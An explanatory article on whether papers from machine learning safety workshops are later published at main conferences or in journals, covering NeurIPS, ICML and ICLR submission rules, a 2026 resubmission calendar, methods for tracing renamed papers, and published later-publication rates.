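# Whether papers from machine learning safety workshops are later published at main conferences or in journals

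## How workshops, main conferences and preprints fit together

Machine learning researchers publish most of their work at large annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has a main track, whose papers pass full peer review and enter the proceedings, the conference's permanent published record. Each also hosts workshops, which are usually one-day meetings on a single topic with their own organisers and papers. Many papers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, first appeared at a workshop. Some, but not all, later appeared in a main track or a journal.

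### Why conferences and not journals

In most sciences, researchers who want recognition for a result send it to a journal, but in computer science the most prestigious venues are generally refereed conferences. Boaz Barak (2016) observed this in *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, a reply to colleagues who wanted the field to "grow up" and hire people on their journal records instead.

Speed is one reason computer scientists favour conferences over journals. The blog post *Can we improve the journal review process in computer science?* (2014) names quick reviewing as a key advantage of conferences, and adds that many people assume faster reviews are less careful. Status is another reason. According to *Choosing a venue*, an undated page of advice on a University of Washington site, conferences have higher standing partly because of a historical accident, and they keep it because the best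 researchers submit to venues that are already prestigious. These are the opinions of people in the field, but citation data give them some support. In *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, Vrettas and Sanderson (2015) analysed the citations of more than 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers, and concluded that computer science places an unusually high value on conferences.

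A main-track paper helps a young safety researcher get a job much more than a workshop paper does.

### What separates a main-track paper from a workshop paper

NeurIPS is a convenient example of a main conference because it publishes its rules in detail. Its *Main Track Handbook* (2026) allows nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, then writes a first summary of the points that could change the outcome. The authors can respond with up to 10,000 characters per review and may include new results. The reviewers and area chair discuss the response, and the area chair、together with a senior area chair, decides whether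 to accept the paper. If it is accepted, NeurIPS makes the reviews and discussion public. *Call For Papers 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) set the paper deadline for 6 May and decisions for 24 September, about twenty weeks later.

*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, more than twice the 9,467 of 2020, and accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.5%. The chairs acknowledge that these decisions are noisy. They needed 20,518 reviewers, and growth on this scale brings in less experienced ones. Even experienced reviewers can struggle with a topic whose expert community is still forming, as AI safety's was for much of its history. A rejection from the main track is therefore weak evidence that a safety paper was bad, and a paper that never got past a workshop may have been unlucky.

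Workshops have a different purpose. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) describes them as an "informal, dynamic venue" for discussing work in progress and future directions. Their reviewing is correspondingly light. The same workshop chairs' *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (2026) asks organisers to recruit enough reviewers for each paper to get three reviews, with no reviewer taking more than three papers. It suggests a paper deadline of 29 August and requires decisions by 29 September, which leaves one month for reviewing and decisions. It does not ask for a round of author responses.

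Workshops once reviewed papers even more lightly. The 2016 blog post *workshops and mini conferences* described reviewing at NeurIPS-style workshops as very light, often with no programme committee, so that the organisers read the submissions themselves. Its example of a typical programme gave 280 minutes to invited talks, 60 to a panel and only 80 to contributed papers. An acceptance from 2016 may therefore reflect less scrutiny than one from 2026.

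Length is a poor guide to whether a paper is a workshop paper or a main-conference paper. *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted – Now What?*, NeurIPS's advice to organisers, recommends that they consider "extended abstracts" of up to four pages, but it also offers sample wording that invites papers of up to nine. A workshop paper can be anything from a sketch of an idea with one experiment to a complete paper like those submitted to the main track.

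A paper is archival if it appears in published proceedings or a journal, and the same work then normally cannot go to another archival venue. A paper is non-archival if it is presented at a workshop but does not appear in any proceedings. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, and Zamzmi and colleagues let each workshop's organisers decide whether to put the accepted papers online. Despite the name, a non-archival paper may stay readable on the web for years. It does not yet count as published, so its authors can still submit it elsewhere, within limits that each conference sets.

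Workshops must themselves compete for a place at a conference. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals were accepted for December 2026. That is about 22%, slightly lower than the main track's acceptance rate for papers the year before. Reviewers assess each proposal's topic, speakers and organisers before any papers are submitted. Each workshop then writes its own call for papers and sets its own standard for accepting them, so the prestige of having a paper accepted at a NeurIPS workshop can vary considerably.

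### Preprints and OpenReview

Most readers do not wait for any of these decisions and read the preprint instead. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly on a site that does not peer-review it, usually arXiv in machine learning. Moderators at arXiv check that a submission is scholarly and in the right category, but they do not referee it. NeurIPS accepts submissions that are already public as preprints, despite its double-blind rule, and tells reviewers not to look for them. It treats arXiv papers the same as published ones when it judges whether two groups did similar work at the same time. A preprint thus gives an author a public date and an audience immediately, and the main track adds the referees' corrections and a mark of quality.

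Some safety papers are an exception, because they now need peer review before they can go on arXiv. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Safety researchers write a fair number of position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or experiment.

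A paper can exist in several versions at once. Matthew Jagielski's undated advice page, *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, gives the example of a paper with a workshop version, a conference version and six arXiv versions. Jagielski recommends citing the conference version, because nobody will object to it, and reading the arXiv version, because authors tend to keep it the most up to date. The same arXiv address may therefore hold the workshop paper at first and the conference paper later.

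Most machine learning conferences and workshops use OpenReview, a nonprofit website, to handle submissions and list accepted papers. In 2025 it supported more than 1,300 conferences and workshops and over 278,000 submissions, according to *A letter from recent supporters*, an appeal for donations by Pineau, Precup and colleagues. NeurIPS requires its workshops to use the site if they take contributed papers. Having everything on one site makes it easier to follow papers from workshops to main tracks, but it also makes different kinds of papers easy to confuse. OpenReview hosts main-track papers, workshop papers, and papers that NeurIPS rejected but whose authors chose to make public. A page on the site shows that a paper was submitted, but whether the paper counts as published depends on the venue and decision listed there.

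### How a workshop paper relates to a conference paper

The student asked Jagielski when to expect a workshop paper to appear at a conference. He replied that there is no single answer, because people submit to workshops for different reasons, and he described three common cases.

The most common pattern, in his view, is an early version followed by a full one. Researchers take preliminary work to a workshop to get comments or, he admits, to have an excuse to attend the conference. Later they write the full paper and submit it to a main track. The gap may be short or very long. He mentions a paper of his own from a 2020 workshop on privacy-preserving machine learning whose full version was still not online when he wrote. Anyone who looked for the full version after a year or two would not have found it, and could not have told whether it had been abandoned or only delayed.

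Other papers stay at the workshop. Sometimes the authors are content with that because the workshop is a good one; Jagielski's example is AISec, a workshop on AI and security. Sometimes they decide that a conference version is not worth the time, because reviewers keep rejecting the paper, a rival has published the same idea first, or they work in industry. The release of ChatGPT meant that one of Jagielski's own workshop papers would have needed more experiments to interest a conference, so he and his co-authors left it at the workshop. A paper that stops at a workshop is therefore not necessarily a failure.

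In the remaining case, authors first submit the full paper to a conference, then bring a shortened version to a workshop to reach a particular community. The conference may already have accepted the paper by then. Jagielski often sees this at community-minded workshops such as TPDP, on differential privacy (a mathematical method of protecting personal data), and GenLaw, on generative AI and the law.

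Jagielski's account may apply only partly to AI safety. He wrote it with the privacy and security of machine learning in mind, and he expects it to reflect the habits of those communities but "probably not far beyond that". Some safety workshops draw on the same people, especially for work on attacks against models. Others draw on people with quite different habits, who may be happy to leave a result on a forum. "Most common" is also an experienced researcher's impression, not the result of a count, so his account gives the categories that a count should use but not the number of papers in each.

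### Moving on after a workshop and moving on because of it

Shortened copies of finished papers are the biggest problem in counting how many workshop papers are published later. If a hypothetical workshop had 100 papers, and 40 of them were in conference proceedings or journals five years later, its later-publication rate (the share of papers that afterwards appear in a peer-reviewed conference or journal) would seem to be 40%. But if conferences had already accepted 15 of those 40 before the workshop met, the workshop did not help those 15 get in. Excluding them leaves 25 out of 85, or 29%. Including such papers always raises the rate, especially at the workshops that attract the most polished work.

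NeurIPS tries to keep published papers out of its workshops. Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers that workshops are not a venue for work already published at other machine learning conferences, and that papers from the main NeurIPS programme should not reappear in them. But they list these rules as expectations rather than hard constraints, and the wording does not exclude a paper still under review elsewhere. Such a paper is awkward to classify, because if the conference accepts it a week after the workshop does, it looks like a workshop paper that was later published even though the workshop played no part in its publication.

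Even when a workshop paper is a genuine early version of a later publication, it is hard to tell whether the workshop helped. It might have helped if a reviewer spotted a missing comparison, someone at the poster session became a co-author, or the deadline forced someone to write a draft. But authors who could get a promising sketch into a workshop might have finished the paper anyway, and many papers from a workshop that picks good ones will be published even if the workshop contributes nothing. A workshop could even hold papers back, because an author who wanted the trip may feel less need to write the full version afterward.

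The best comparison would be between papers that a workshop narrowly accepted and papers that it narrowly rejected. Workshops seldom list the papers they reject, so the evidence will usually be weaker, such as a full paper that includes an acknowledgement of the workshop's reviewers or an experiment they asked for.

A safety workshop is a machine learning conference workshop whose call for papers centres on AI safety, alignment (getting a system to pursue what people actually want), robustness to attack or closely related work. Workshops on reliability and on attacks against models were running by the late 2010s. In 2022, the organisers of the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop said that, to their knowledge, it was the first workshop at a leading conference to explicitly discuss existential risk from AI. The NeurIPS list for 2026 includes a third workshop on the safety and security of AI agents and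 another on the security of language models.

No published study appears to have measured how often papers from these workshops are later published at main conferences or in journals. Researchers could take the papers that safety workshops accepted before any conference or journal had, then identify and count those that later appeared in a main track or a journal. They could also examine how those papers differed from the rest, and whether they would have been published there without the workshop.

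## The rules and dates that allow a workshop paper to be submitted again

A paper can be presented at a safety workshop and later published at a main conference only if the conference allows submissions already presented at a workshop and the workshop allows papers intended for publication elsewhere. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have almost the same policy on workshop papers, while the policies of individual workshops vary much more.

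### What the main conferences allow

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all forbid dual submission, which means submitting work that is already published or under review at another venue, but all three make an exception for workshops. NeurIPS lets authors submit the same work to its main track and to non-archival workshops. ICML's 2026 call for papers excludes anything "identical, or substantially similar" to a paper that another conference or journal has published or accepted, or is reviewing, but it allows work presented at workshops without published proceedings. The current ICLR guidelines, for the 2027 conference, also exempt workshop papers and define workshops as venues with no publication proceedings.

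A workshop paper on OpenReview can be submitted to ICML with only the author names removed, even if hundreds of people have read it, because the exemption does not require new results or a longer text. A paper in a published volume cannot be resubmitted this way, even if it is only four pages long.

The exemption does not cover a second conference. NeurIPS prohibits authors from sending a paper to another archival venue while it is reviewing that paper, and it can reject the paper for this at any point until the programme is final. A safety paper can therefore be under review at only one main conference at a time, though it can be presented at several workshops in the same month.

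### When a reviewer recognises the paper

AI safety has been a small field for most of its history, so a main-track reviewer may well have seen the workshop poster for a paper they are reviewing. NeurIPS instructs reviewers in this position to treat the submission as legitimate and not to mention the workshop paper in their review.

The reason is anonymity, since public workshop papers usually name their authors. If a reviewer wrote "I saw this at last year's safety workshop", the other reviewers could find those names with one search. NeurIPS can keep that knowledge from spreading, even though the first reviewer already has it.

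A workshop acceptance earns a paper no formal credit in the main track, because reviewers may not mention it and authors cannot do so without identifying themselves. The restriction on reviewers also protects authors, since a reviewer cannot complain in writing that the idea is already familiar from a workshop. NeurIPS tells authors to leave acknowledgements out of their submissions, so they can thank a workshop's reviewers only in the final version. It similarly tells reviewers who have refereed the same paper for another venue to read it carefully again and not assume that it is unchanged.

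ICML lets authors give talks about a paper during review, as long as nobody advertises it as an ICML submission. A workshop poster is fine if it does not name the conference reviewing the work.

### Workshops that publish proceedings

Some safety workshops have published proceedings, including SafeAI, held with the general AI conference AAAI, and AISafety, held with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). SafeAI's *Best Paper Award* page lists Peter He, Borja G. Leon and Francesco Belardinelli as the 2022 winners, for a method of making reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) avoid unsafe actions.

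An author who publishes in such a volume immediately gets a permanent, citable publication, which may matter to someone finishing a degree or working in a field where main machine learning conferences carry less weight. However, the paper loses the exemption. ICML and ICLR will not consider the same paper or a substantially similar one, and NeurIPS will treat the published version as prior work and judge the new submission by what it adds. The author can still write a follow-up with substantial new results, but neither ICML nor ICLR defines how much has to be new, so the author has to guess how much a program chair would require.

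At AISSH (2026), a workshop on AI for social good that includes safety among its themes, authors presented abstracts on 2 June 2026. The organisers then invited expanded, full-length papers by 7 August for formal proceedings with Springer Nature. Authors could therefore present first and decide afterwards whether to publish there, and those who declined could presumably still submit the full paper to a main conference.

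These rules affect any count of later publications. SafeAI papers are already in published proceedings, and their authors cannot simply resubmit them, so a low rate of later main-track publication would be weak evidence about their quality. Pooling them with NeurIPS workshop papers, which authors were free to resubmit, would be a mistake.

### Several papers from one project

Even when every workshop is non-archival, authors can get into difficulty by splitting one piece of work into too many conference papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced a stricter policy on "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on the same theme. They thought generative AI was making the problem worse.

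ICML 2026 treats all papers submitted by the same author as prior work for one another. If two are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other in its main text, and the authors must supply anonymised copies of the cited submissions. ICML may reject papers that break these rules without review, or reject everything that any of their authors submitted. A group leader can therefore lose a whole year's ICML submissions because a student split one paper into several, even if the leader did not know.

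The policy concerns papers submitted to ICML at the same time, so it poses no risk to a single workshop paper that is expanded into a single conference paper. But suppose a team presented three short papers from one project at three different workshops. If the team expands all three for the same ICML deadline, each must be a worthwhile contribution even when the other two are treated as already known. Merging them is often safer. Three workshop papers then lead to one publication, and anyone calculating the rate of later publication has to decide whether to count one success or three.

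NeurIPS has a similar rule against "thin slicing", which means submitting two or more very similar papers in the hope that one gets in. The conference may reject all of them.

### What the workshops accept

Workshop rules, by contrast, restrict work that is already finished. Zamzmi and colleagues want published and main-track papers kept out of NeurIPS workshops. They apply the restriction on main-track work even to invited talks, and they expect organisers to explain in their proposals how they will discourage people from presenting finalised work.

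Organisers at other conferences have been much more relaxed. In *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), an announcement to its mailing list, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed work at any stage, including papers already accepted to the ICML main track and papers under review at NeurIPS. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, and many people study it for safety reasons.) The page for Trustworthy AI for Good's *ICML 2026 Workshop* allowed work already submitted to or published at other venues. A workshop with the same name is on NeurIPS's 2026 list for Paris, but the NeurIPS workshop chairs' guidance is much stricter.

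The deadlines of those two ICML workshops made it easy to submit the same manuscript to NeurIPS as well. ICML had suggested 24 April as the deadline for workshop papers, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop closed on 8 May and Trustworthy AI for Good, after an extension, on 9 May. The NeurIPS main-track deadline was 6 May, so an author could submit a paper there and send it to either workshop two or three days later. The author would then have finished the NeurIPS version before any workshop reviewer saw the paper.

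The organisers of SeT-LLM, a workshop on secure and trustworthy language models held in Jeju, South Korea, in August 2026, accepted submissions under review elsewhere but did not invite published papers. The organisers of AdvML-Frontiers' *The 3rd New Frontiers*, a 2024 workshop on attacks against models, also allowed concurrent submission, but made authors responsible for checking the other venue's policy. Checking is sensible for any workshop, because its organisers cannot waive another venue's rules.

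The *LLM Safety and Security Workshop* in Copenhagen is the most extreme case, since it reversed the NeurIPS rule. Its organisers invited posters only for work accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML, certain security conferences, or safety and security workshops associated with those conferences, so the meeting gave finished work another audience.

### One paper through the 2026 calendar

The rules leave many opportunities for resubmission, but the dates rule some of them out. The table shows how the NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML calendars apply to a paper finished in the spring of 2026. The ICML dates for 2027 are provisional.

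| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | NeurIPS main-track paper deadline |
| 22 July | NeurIPS sends reviews to authors |
| 29 August | Suggested deadline for NeurIPS workshop papers |
| 18 September | ICLR 2027 abstract deadline |
| 24 September | NeurIPS main-track decisions |
| 25 September | ICLR 2027 paper deadline |
| 29 September | Last day for NeurIPS workshop decisions |
| 11–13 December | NeurIPS workshops in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta |
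| 16 December | ICLR 2027 decisions |
| 14 January 2027 | ICML 2027 abstract deadline |
| 22 January 2027 | ICML 2027 paper deadline |
| 3 May 2027 | ICML 2027 decisions |

Authors who submit to the NeurIPS main track in May have had their reviews for more than five weeks by 29 August and have finished their discussion with the reviewers, so they have a fair idea of their chances of acceptance. They may then submit the same work to a NeurIPS safety workshop as well, and poor scores are a good reason to do so.

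The ICLR abstract deadline comes next, six days before the NeurIPS decision, while NeurIPS still forbids submission to another archival venue. Neither conference's dual-submission policy states whether registering an abstract counts as submitting the paper, so cautious authors would ask the program chairs first. ICLR deletes submissions withdrawn before the paper deadline, so authors could register an abstract and withdraw it if NeurIPS accepts the paper.

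If the NeurIPS main track accepts the paper on 24 September, the authors should withdraw any abstract they have submitted to ICLR. Under the workshop chairs' guidance, they should also withdraw the paper from the workshop.

If NeurIPS rejects a paper, its authors have one day to submit it to ICLR, provided they registered an abstract. An earlier version of the ICLR timetable set the paper deadline at 16 September, which would have excluded anyone still waiting for a NeurIPS decision. A day is enough to change the formatting, since both conferences allow nine pages of main text at submission, but not enough for a new experiment. Authors can upload a revised version during ICLR's public discussion, which ends on 18 November, although reviewers may ignore changes that depart too far from the original.

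Authors may also prefer to wait. NeurIPS makes a rejected paper public only if its authors choose that within two weeks, whereas ICLR publishes every submission with its authors' names after decisions are released. ICLR advises anyone unsure of their work to "please keep working rather than submitting now". Authors who have published only at workshops also face a limit on submissions, because workshops are not on the list of venues that qualify someone as an established author. If nobody on a team has published at a listed venue, each member can be on only one such submission. ICLR reports that about 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. It rejected a quarter of those without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers.

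The workshop announces its decisions by 29 September. If a paper is accepted, its authors can present it in December while ICLR continues its review. Rejection means they can't present a poster at the workshop, but it doesn't affect their options elsewhere.

A NeurIPS 2026 workshop has little chance to shape a paper that goes on to ICLR 2027. The ICLR paper deadline falls four days before the last date for NeurIPS workshop decisions, so authors may submit to ICLR before they have read any workshop reviews. They can still use those reviews in the November revision, but comments made at the poster in December could affect only the final version, which they prepare in the new year if the paper is accepted. They also can't add someone they meet at the workshop as a coauthor, because ICLR does not allow new names after the abstract deadline.

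ICML is the first of the three conferences where the workshop could lead to substantial changes in the submitted paper. Authors have about six weeks between the December workshops and the ICML paper deadline, enough for another experiment or a thorough rewrite, and they can add a co-author before the abstract deadline. If the paper is under review at ICLR, they must wait for that decision on 16 December. If ICLR rejects it, they would have 37 days left, because ICLR treats rejected papers as non-archival and allows authors to submit them elsewhere. ICML has not yet posted its 2027 call for papers, and the plan assumes that it will keep the 2026 workshop exemption.

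While ICML reviews the paper, the authors could present it at another workshop. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* suggests a paper deadline of 1 February 2027 for workshops at the end of April, a few days before the ICML decision. If ICML rejects the paper on 3 May, the NeurIPS deadline may be only days later (in 2026, it was 6 May).

A team can therefore get three full main-track reviews in just under a year, with a workshop or two in between. If each conference accepted 24.5% of papers, as NeurIPS did in 2025, and each decision were independent, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.755³, or about 57%. The real figure for a batch of workshop papers would be lower, because some papers are weak enough to fail every time, and many authors give up after one rejection or never submit. Repeated attempts alone could still turn a modest acceptance rate into a fairly high later-publication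 rate, even if the workshops did not improve the papers.

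## How a paper's later publication is traced and how the rate is calculated

Counting how many workshop papers later reached a conference or journal requires searching for each one. The search is difficult because authors rename papers, add co-authors and merge projects. When a search finds nothing, the authors may have abandoned the paper or published it under another title.

### Following the papers from one workshop

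Tracing starts with the workshop's full list of accepted papers. Starting from authors' own websites, or from papers that people in the field remember, would push the rate up, because both favour papers that did well. Even an official list can contain duplicates. The page for ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* workshop, held on 23 July 2021, lists more than 100 papers. Several of its contributed talks appear again among the posters, and one poster is listed twice, so counting every entry would include some papers more than once. Searching OpenReview alone would probably miss papers from the 2021 NeurIPS workshop *Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems*, which took submissions through a different system, CMT.

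The next step is to search for each title on OpenReview, Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science bibliography. If that fails, a later version can often be found on the authors' publication pages or by searching for the first author's name with a phrase from the abstract. A candidate counts as a later version if it shares an author and reports the same central result, which usually has to be checked by reading both abstracts. Some cases need a rule set in advance. If three workshop papers were merged into one conference paper, for example, it makes sense to count three successes, because the rate is a share of workshop papers, and to report the number of separate publications as well.

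For each match, the person counting records the venue and the date it accepted the paper. The acceptance date matters more than the publication date because proceedings can come out months after the decision. If a conference or journal had accepted the paper before the workshop met, the person counting leaves it out of the calculation entirely. This check is necessary even for workshops that refused published papers, as *Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems* did.

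Every paper also needs the same length of follow-up. In a count made in December 2026, papers from a 2021 workshop would have had five years to be published and papers from a 2025 workshop only one, so the older workshop would look more successful even if its papers were no better. One year after a December workshop is long enough for a paper to get a decision from ICML in May and another from NeurIPS in September, but not to go through many rejections or a slow journal's review. Three years seems a reasonable minimum. A paper accepted after the follow-up period ends should not count, even if the person counting knows about it.

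The last step is to separate "not published" from "not found". A workshop paper is classed as "not published" if there is positive evidence that it wasn't published later, such as an author's current publication list that still gives only the workshop. If the search found neither a later version nor such evidence, the paper is classed as "not found".

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that 71.2% of the 24,900 submissions ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2025 never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. This is best read as the share that one search did not find, because the paper's own data make it hard to accept that so many never reappeared. The study matched 27,843 of all 36,113 ICLR submissions, accepted and rejected, to a record in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Even if all 11,213 accepted papers were among the matches,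 at least 16,630 rejected ones were too, or about two-thirds of all rejections. Some of those records may be only the original ICLR submission, which would explain part of the gap. Papers rejected in 2025 had also had little time to be published elsewhere.

Stricter matching creates a different gap. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) follows papers with ethics concerns through repeated submissions to ICLR, and includes only those it could confidently identify as resubmissions. It acknowledges that it may have missed projects that people abandoned entirely.

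### One project under three titles

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known safety paper from the ICML 2022 proceedings, but searching for its title would not lead back to the workshop where it first appeared. It concerns agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In the main experiment, also described in the arXiv version (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent learned to play a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin, because it had learned to move right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

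The project had two earlier titles. On 23 June 2021, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) posted *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work. A month later, the ICML workshop on uncertainty and robustness listed a poster by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The poster is clearly from the same project, because the first two sentences of its abstract on ICML's page are almost identical to those in the 2022 proceedings, except that "objective robustness failures" became "goal misgeneralization" in the proceedings.

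Langosco and colleagues explain in a footnote that they took the new name from a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues. Rohin Shah had also commented on the forum post, so they could easily have got the idea for the name without the workshop.

The author list also changed. The workshop page lists two people, the proceedings list five, and the arXiv version lists those five plus Laurent Orseau. The lead author's surname also has a shorter and a longer form. A program that required identical author lists would reject the match.

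The arXiv version also has a formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which builds on earlier work by Orseau and is not mentioned in the workshop abstract. The definition compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes through a test environment. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if a goal-directed agent produced it, averaged over possible goals. p_dev(τ) is the probability if an unoptimised policy produced it, averaged over such policies. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that it fails at the task but still behaves as though it were pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. They also found that two parts of their coin-seeking agent had learned different substitutes for the real goal. The part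 that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the part that predicts reward had learned to value a location.

Looser title matching would not necessarily have connected the workshop paper to the conference paper. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *TopVenues*, a database of security papers, measured the similarity of two titles by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. One of their measurements required a score of at least 0.55 and a shared author. The workshop and conference titles share four words ("in", "deep", "reinforcement" and "learning") out of eight, which gives 0.5, so the pair would fail. The pair would pass with a threshold of 0.5, but any other title made of two words followed by "in Deep Reinforcement Learning" would also score high enough. The forum title shares no words with the conference title.

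Dates can also cause errors. The preprint appeared on arXiv in May 2021, before the workshop, and the same arXiv page now holds the ICML 2022 text under the new title. Someone who sees the new title with the original date might conclude that the finished paper predated the workshop and wrongly exclude it from the count.

### How many papers an exact-title search misses

The best evidence on how often papers are published under a new title comes from *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which followed 141,961 computer science preprints first posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. It found that 65.7% had been published under the same title and 11.4% under a different one, for a total of 77.1%. A search for exact titles would therefore have missed about 15% of the published papers (11.4/77.1).

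Lin and colleagues matched preprints to publications in stages, starting with the easiest matches. For 28.7% of the preprints, the arXiv record listed a publication venue or a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign to papers. Relying on those records alone would have missed more than 60% of the published papers. For the rest, they searched DBLP and Crossref, the main registry of DOIs, for a publication with the same title whose authors included the preprint's first author. This matched another 37.0% of the preprints.

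To find renamed papers, they trained a language model called SciBERT to judge whether two titles belonged to the same work. The positive examples were pairs of titles from arXiv papers whose title had changed between versions. One paper on segmenting images of rectal cancer had four titles in four versions, which made six pairs. For negative examples, the researchers searched Crossref for a preprint's title and kept the results that shared no author with it. They accepted a match if the model gave it a probability above 0.5 and the preprint's first author was among the candidate's authors. They had hoped to compare abstracts too, but Crossref had too few of them.

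The model was right on 78% of its test pairs, compared with 50% for the fuzzy title matching that Lin and colleagues used as a baseline. The 11.4% is therefore still a rough estimate. The negative examples in the training data never shared an author, so the model was not trained to tell a renamed paper from a different paper on a similar subject by the same person. Checking the first author does not help, since both papers would pass. Some of the 11.4% may therefore be follow-up papers rather than renamed versions of the workshop papers.

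For workshop papers, though, 15% is more likely to be too low than too high. Lin and colleagues' group of renamed papers covers only those whose authors had not updated the title on arXiv. If the new title is on arXiv, as it is for Langosco and colleagues' paper, an exact search for it finds the published version. But a workshop's list of accepted papers usually keeps the old title, and an exact search for that would miss the published version. Workshop papers also tend to be at an earlier stage than preprints, so their titles have more time to change. If 40% of a workshop's papers were later published, the measured rate would be 34% if exact matching missed 15% of those, and 28% if it missed 30%.

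### Three rates from the same papers

Even a good search misses some papers, and the rate then depends heavily on how those papers are counted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) provide an example in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. As program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, they had the complete list of the 1,264 papers that were not accepted. Seven years later, they searched Semantic Scholar for papers with similar titles that listed the original contact author as an author.

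They found 680. Of these, 427 had been published in other venues, 177 were only on arXiv, and 76 were online as PDFs with no venue. That leaves 584 papers with no trace. If P is the number of papers found in a venue, U the number found but unpublished, and M the number missing, there are three ways to state the result:

| Calculation | Result | What it assumes about the 584 missing papers |
|---|---|---|
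| P / (P + U + M) = 427 / 1,264 | 34% | None was published |
| P / (P + U) = 427 / 680 | 63% | They were published as often as the papers found |
| (P + M) / (P + U + M) = 1,011 / 1,264 | 80% | All were published |

The true rate is probably below 63%. That figure leaves out the papers about which nothing is known, and these were probably published less often than the others, because publication makes a paper much easier to find. The true rate is also likely to be above 34%, since some of the missing papers must have been published under titles changed beyond recognition. The 80% is an upper limit only if the 253 papers classed as unpublished really were unpublished.

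The rate depends even more on which venues are counted. Of the 1,264 rejected papers, 33 were later published at ICML, 15 at a later NeurIPS and 13 at ICLR. Counting only those three conferences gives a rate of 5%, compared with 34% for all venues. The most common destination was AAAI, a general AI conference, with 72 papers. Its deadline was six days after the NeurIPS decisions. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics with a deadline a month after the decisions, accepted 57. Authors seem to have submitted to whichever conference had the next deadline, so a workshop's date may also affect where its papers are later published.

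A rejected paper can be published later without having improved. In an experiment at the same conference, two separate committees reviewed 166 of the submissions and disagreed about 43. A paper that one committee rejected had about an 18% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 26% for all papers in the experiment. A rejected paper therefore has a real chance on a second attempt, but a lower one than if the decisions were independent.

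Cortes and Lawrence also compared review scores with citations. Rejected papers with higher scores tended to have more citations, among those they could find, but the correlation was weak (0.22). Accepted papers showed no significant correlation. Some rejected papers received hundreds or thousands of citations, and the most cited had more than all but two of the 414 accepted papers. These results leave out the 584 missing papers, which probably had few citations.

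### Two recent comparisons and why they do not settle the question

Two studies from 2026 give later-publication rates for preprints closer in subject to AI safety. Barbieri and colleagues took 5,185 preprints posted in arXiv's security category in 2023 and found that 330 of them, or 6.4%, later appeared at one of four leading security conferences. They searched proceedings only through 2025 and matched papers by title, so they missed papers published after that and probably some that had been renamed. The rate is low mainly because they counted only four conferences, so a preprint on attacks against language models that was published at ICML would be treated as unpublished.

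They also found that 15.9% of preprints got in when at least one author had already published at one of the four conferences, compared with 1.0% of the rest. Two workshops could therefore have very different later-publication rates just because one attracted more established researchers.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the evidence that companies, universities and others cited in 2,664 comments to US regulators about AI. The comments cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) were later published in a peer-reviewed venue. Where a comment gave a DOI or an arXiv identifier, the researchers used it to identify the paper, which avoids the problem of changed titles at that stage. Otherwise they searched Crossref and accepted only close matches. They think their rate is lower than earlier figures for computer science because many of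 the preprints were recent and had not had time to be published.

| Source | Papers followed | Publications counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Computer science preprints, 2008–2017 | Journals, conferences, books and other reviewed venues | 77.1% |
| Tran and colleagues | Preprints cited in comments on AI regulation | Any peer-reviewed venue | 43.5% |
| Cortes and Lawrence | Papers not accepted by NeurIPS 2014 | Any other venue | 34% to 80% |
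| Barbieri and colleagues | Security preprints from 2023 | Four security conferences | 6.4% |

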